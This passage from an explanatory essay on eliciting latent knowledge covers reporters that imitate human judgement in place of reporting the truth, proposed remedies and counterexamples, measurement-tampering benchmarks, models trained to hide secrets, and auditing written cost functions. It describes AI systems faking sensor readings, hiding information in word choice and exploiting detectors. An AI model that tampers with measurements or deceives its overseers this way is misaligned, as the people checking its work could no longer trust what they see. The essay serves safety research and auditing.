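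The problem is less serious for the warehouse robot, because an auditor can read "turn the crate around" in the log and ask why. It is most serious for plans too long or too unfamiliar for people to understand.

### Two reporters that training can't tell apart

The obvious approach is to add a *reporter*, a network that takes the predictor's latent state and a question, such as "Is the diamond on the pedestal?", and outputs an answer. People train it on situations they fully understand, including some obvious tampering, and hope it will also answer correctly in situations they don't understand.

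Two very different reporters would do equally well in this training. The *direct translator* converts the predictor's representation into an answer. For example, if the predictor stores what is at each point in space, the translator goes through the points until it finds the diamond. The *human simulator* uses only the actions and the video, and answers with what a person would conclude from them.

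| Situation | Direct translator | Human simulator | In the training data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in place | "Yes" | "Yes" | Yes |
| Thief visibly takes the diamond | "No" | "No" | Yes |
| Thief visibly covers the camera and takes the diamond | "No" | "No" | Yes |
| Thief takes the diamond behind a perfect picture | "No" | "Yes" | No, because nobody could label it correctly |

Mistakes in the labels favour the human simulator. If people mislabel five of 1,000 videos, the direct translator has five correct answers marked wrong, while the human simulator makes the same five mistakes and gets full marks. Without any mistakes, the two are tied, and the result depends on which one training happens to find. Christiano and colleagues think it could well be the translator, since the predictor has already done most of the computation, but they want a method that doesn't depend on luck.

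Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, proved that no feedback-based training method that depends only on an agent's behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even if all the feedback during training is correct. In their example, an AI system answers questions about the weather using reports of temperature, rainfall and wind. Nobody measures sunshine, so the developers can't reward an answer about sunshine for being true, only for fitting what they do observe. Such training may still produce an honest agent. The theorem also doesn't cover methods that examine the inside of the network, so an auditor with the weights could still try those.

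*Is ELK enough?* considers a more extreme plan, in which the system disconnects every sensor from reality and supplies the readings that would have resulted if it had done nothing. The predictor can then forecast the readings perfectly without keeping track of the diamond. It could leave out whatever doesn't affect its sensors, just as a value-equivalent model can leave out whatever doesn't affect its values. Even the most honest reporter would then have no information about the diamond to translate.

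### Remedies and their counterexamples

Christiano and colleagues present much of their work as a game in which a builder proposes a training method and a breaker looks for a plausible situation where the method produces a dishonest reporter. One such situation is enough to reject the proposal, so these counterexamples show that a method is not guaranteed to work, but not that it would usually fail.

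One proposal is to have a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool other people who watch the video, and then label the result truthfully. Suppose there are a hundred ways to hack the camera. The observer thinks of only three, and the operator uses a different one, so the observer concludes that all is well. A reporter that imitates this observer gets the label wrong, but one that imitates a more thorough observer, who checks all hundred, gets every label right. That reporter would still miss an attack based on physics that no person understands.

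AI assistants could teach people that physics, but training a network to acquire knowledge may take much less computing than any process people can follow. A network might predict how proteins fold long before anyone has enough computing for a system that explains why they fold that way. If explaining everything the predictor has learned takes far more computing than training it did, people will still be unable to understand some tampering.

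Other proposals change which reporter the training prefers, for example by penalising complexity. This could favour the direct translator, which only needs a dictionary from the predictor's terms into human ones, over the human simulator, which has to contain a model of how people reason about the world. But the dictionary gets longer as the predictor gets more detailed. If the predictor represents a room as atoms, working out how many people are in it could take a more complicated network than imitating a person who watches the video.

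Training could instead penalise reporters that depend on the last steps of the predictor's computation. This should favour the honest translator, which can answer as soon as the predictor has worked out where the diamond is, over the human simulator, which needs the finished video. The penalty can fail if a careful thief hacks the camera first and takes the diamond only if nobody will ever notice. Once the thief controls the camera, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but whether it will disappear is still undecided. A reporter that answers with what people will believe can therefore finish earlier than an honest one.

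The Alignment Research Center then held a contest in early 2022. According to its *ELK prize results*, the center received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, although most submissions explored approaches that its researchers had already considered. In one prize-winning idea, a thief raises a screen in front of the camera to show a film of the diamond. The screen takes one second to go up on the first attempt, half a second on the next, and so on. On the tenth attempt it goes up between two frames, so nobody can see it happen. A human simulator answers "stolen" for the first nine attempts and "safe" for the tenth, although almost nothing in the world has changed between the last two. Training could therefore penalise such jumps.

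This fails if the predictor doesn't represent similar situations by similar latent states. If its state works like a list of sentences, adding "not" to one of them barely changes the state but completely changes the situation, so an honest reporter's answers would also change abruptly.

Another proposal rewards a reporter if its answers help a second AI system with a task, since true answers should be more useful. But a reporter could hide the useful information in its choice of words, or in its answers to questions that nobody can check.

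In 2021, Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%. The penalties have to be applied during training, so they don't help an auditor who examines the system afterwards. The auditor could still use the attempts with the screen to test a finished reporter. If the reporter's answer changes exactly when people can no longer see the tampering, the reporter is probably imitating them.

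### Measurement tampering

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) turned the vault scenario into an experiment with language models. *Measurement tampering* means manipulating several measurements at once to make a bad outcome look good. The researchers built four text datasets in which each text has several measurements and a true answer, and they withheld the true answers from the detectors during training.

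In the vault dataset, each text is a short Python program. It starts with a list that contains a diamond. Then a "protector" and a "robber" each run some code. Three measurements follow: the greatest shine of any object in the list, the greatest hardness, and whether the printed description of the list includes the word "Diamond". In one example, the protector's code adds a rock as hard as a diamond and rewrites two functions so that the shine and description measurements are always positive. The robber's code then removes the diamond. All three measurements are positive, which makes this a *fake positive*. If the diamond were still there, it would be a *real positive*.

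The training data contained 5,000 trusted programs, built from simple actions that never led to tampering, and 20,000 untrusted ones. Of the untrusted programs, 40% were real positives, which had perfect measurements and kept the diamond, and 10% were fake positives, which had perfect measurements but lost it. One in five untrusted programs with perfect measurements had therefore lost the diamond.

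The researchers trained a language model to predict the measurements, including those that result from tampering, and tried to turn it into a detector without using the true answers. One technique relies on failed tampering. If a program fakes only two of the three measurements, the results disagree, which shows that something is wrong. The researchers trained a probe to distinguish the model's internal states for such programs from its states for trusted ones. They then applied the probe to programs whose measurements were all positive, hoping that successful and failed tampering produce similar internal states.

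They graded each detector by its AUROC for telling real positives from fake ones. The same measure shows how well the model predicted individual measurements:

| Dataset | Predicting measurements (AUROC) | Detecting fake positives |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | 0.97 | Four techniques beat the simple baselines |
| Stories about an AI with a profit target | 0.92 | The failed-tampering probe was best, but far from perfect |
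| Conditions that a text meets | 0.84 | The failed-tampering probe was notably better than the baselines |
| Correctness of a program | 0.77 | No technique clearly beat the baselines |

Roger and colleagues contradict themselves about the vault. They write in the text that no technique came close to a probe trained on the true answers, but in a summary table they list four that did. Overall, they conclude that detection is possible but could be much better.

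An auditor would need three things that this experiment took for granted: a way to identify past cases that certainly involved no tampering, several measurements that can fail separately, and access to the model's weights for the probes. The packing station has only one camera, so it does not meet the second requirement.

An auditor without the true answers also couldn't tell which technique to trust. The best technique varied between datasets, and Roger and colleagues used the true answers to decide which ones to present in the main part of their paper. The probes only rank cases by suspicion, so the auditor would still have to choose a threshold for rejecting plans.

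### Models with known secrets

Other researchers have trained models to give answers that conflict with their internal knowledge, as *Attention Gathers, MLPs Compose* (2026) describes. In 2023, Mallen and colleagues produced "quirky" language models that made systematic errors whenever, for example, the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Probes on the middle layers could often still recover the correct answer. In 2025, Cywiński and colleagues trained models to use a secret, such as a particular word or the user's gender, while denying any knowledge of it. In both cases, the researchers had planted the error or secret themselves, so they could check whether a method had found it, which an auditor usually can't do.

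In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) tried to improve the training instead. Their method adds a description of the grader, including its reliability, to every training example. After training, the developers tell the model that its grader is perfect.

In one experiment, a language model with seven billion parameters had to decide whether proposed answers to simple addition problems were correct. It earned 1 point for rejecting a wrong answer and *s* points for accepting one, where *s* is the grader's suggestibility, so accepting wrong answers scored higher whenever *s* was above 1. During training *s* ranged from 0.5 to 1.5, and the researchers then tested the model with a description that set *s* to zero.

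The model accepted wrong answers 47.9% of the time after training without descriptions and 21.6% of the time after training with them. When the researchers shuffled the descriptions so that they no longer matched the rewards, the rate was 47.6%, so the improvement didn't come from the extra text alone. The 21.6% is an average over nine training runs. The method worked in six of them, but in the other three the model kept its original tendency to agree.

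The model could learn from examples in which telling the truth was rewarded, and each example came with an accurate description of its grader. The vault's owners have no such descriptions, because they don't know which of their judgements are wrong. If they could identify the videos that fooled people, they would already have solved much of the problem.

None of these experiments involved a planner that searches for ways around the detector. If a reporter's answer becomes part of the score, the planner will favour plans for which the reporter wrongly answers that the diamond is safe, much as longer searches on Wall seemed to exploit the round-trip check. A detector will therefore tend to perform better on a fixed set of examples than in use.

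### A cost that engineers write

The vault's score is a learned imitation of human judgement, so nobody can read what it rewards. LeCun (2022) proposes a design that includes a cost engineers write themselves. Its cost module computes an agent's "discomfort" from two parts. The *intrinsic cost* is fixed in advance, like the warehouse robot's penalties for delay and contact, and the *critic* is a learned value function for that cost. An actor module then searches for the actions with the lowest total cost.

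In later talks, LeCun (2023) calls such systems "objective-driven AI". He argues that they would be controllable and steerable, because a system that acts only to lower its cost does what the people who set that cost asked for. Engineers could also add guardrails, which are fixed terms that assign a high cost to dangerous outcomes whatever the task. Dina reports that LeCun was still promoting world models in July 2026, when he argued on stage that large language models won't lead to real intelligence.

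LeCun's argument has some force for an auditor, who can read a fixed formula, change one term and rerun the decision. But the cost may not be entirely fixed, because Meta AI also describes a configurator module that sets up the cost for each task, possibly by adjusting its parameters. An auditor therefore needs the settings for the particular decision as well as the code.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objects that the design has an unsolved technical alignment problem. He compares the intrinsic cost to innate human drives, such as the one that makes pain unpleasant. LeCun hopes for machines that are kind and empathetic as well as controllable, and Byrnes accepts that this kind of design might produce them. But nobody has worked out which intrinsic cost would lead to such behaviour, so being able to read and fix the cost doesn't yet help much.

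Even simple rules have gaps. A robot told to stay at least one metre from people can park in front of a fire exit without breaking the rule. Byrnes points out that a plan people regard as exploiting a gap would be a clever solution from the AI's perspective.

*H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* replies to Byrnes by suggesting changes to LeCun's design, which is also known as H-JEPA. It offers only "systemic responses", not solutions, to the problem of clever but unwanted plans, so Byrnes's main objection still stands. It proposes, for example, that agents reason from scientific models instead of intuition, and that people keep working to bring all agents into agreement on those models. It adds that the problem is unsolved even among humans.

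Engineers don't have to write a perfect cost function on the first attempt. When they find the robot in front of the fire exit, they can add a term for exits. This approach is reasonable for a machine with one job in a building that people can inspect. It works much less well when a failure looks like a success, as with the dented crate, because nobody learns that a term is missing.

### What an auditor can read from a cost

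Suppose the warehouse robot's cost is 1 point per second and 100 points for touching anything, plus a guardrail of 1,000 points for coming within a metre of a person. The planner minimises the average cost over its predictions. An auditor can work out the robot's trade-offs from these numbers. A 5% chance of contact adds 5 points to the average cost, and so does a 0.5% chance of coming too close to a packer, so the robot will accept either risk to save six seconds.

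The guardrail therefore penalizes close encounters but doesn't forbid them. To forbid them, the software would have to discard every plan whose predicted chance of one exceeds some limit, however much time the plan saves. An auditor can find out that the guardrail is only a penalty without running the robot, and managers and packers can then debate whether the penalty is the right size.

However, the formula needs to know where people are, and a learned model supplies that information. If the model mistakes a crouching packer for a pallet, the guardrail adds nothing. The formula also covers only the simulated ten seconds, and a learned critic estimates the rest. The parts of a score differ in how much an auditor can learn by inspecting them:

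| Part of the score | What an auditor can read | What stays unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Written formula | Its terms, their prices and what it omits | Whether inputs such as "person" mean what their names suggest |
| Learned reward or imitation of human judgement | Its training examples and its output on test cases | What it will reward in unfamiliar outcomes |
| Critic or value function | Its estimate for a given state | Which future events the estimate reflects |
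| Distance to a goal image | The goal image | Which differences count most, and anything outside the picture |

Meta AI explains that every module in LeCun's design is *differentiable*, meaning that software can calculate how a small change in a module's input would affect its output. For the learned parts, an auditor can use this to find which numbers in a predicted state raise or lower the cost. If a probe reads a packer's position from certain numbers, and changing them has no effect on the cost, then the cost does not take the packer's position into account in that situation.

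The auditor needs a different test for the dented crate. The auditor lets the robot inspect two crates from all sides, one undamaged and one dented, and has it simulate setting each one down with an undamaged side facing the camera. The predicted images are the same. If the scores are also the same, the score depends only on appearance. The auditor then trains a probe to distinguish the two simulated states. If the probe succeeds, the world model has kept information about the dent, and the operator can add a penalty for damage. If the probe fails, the information may be missing from the simulation, and a camera on the other side of the packing station would be a better remedy. The auditor can only run this test for kinds of hidden damage that somebody has thought of.
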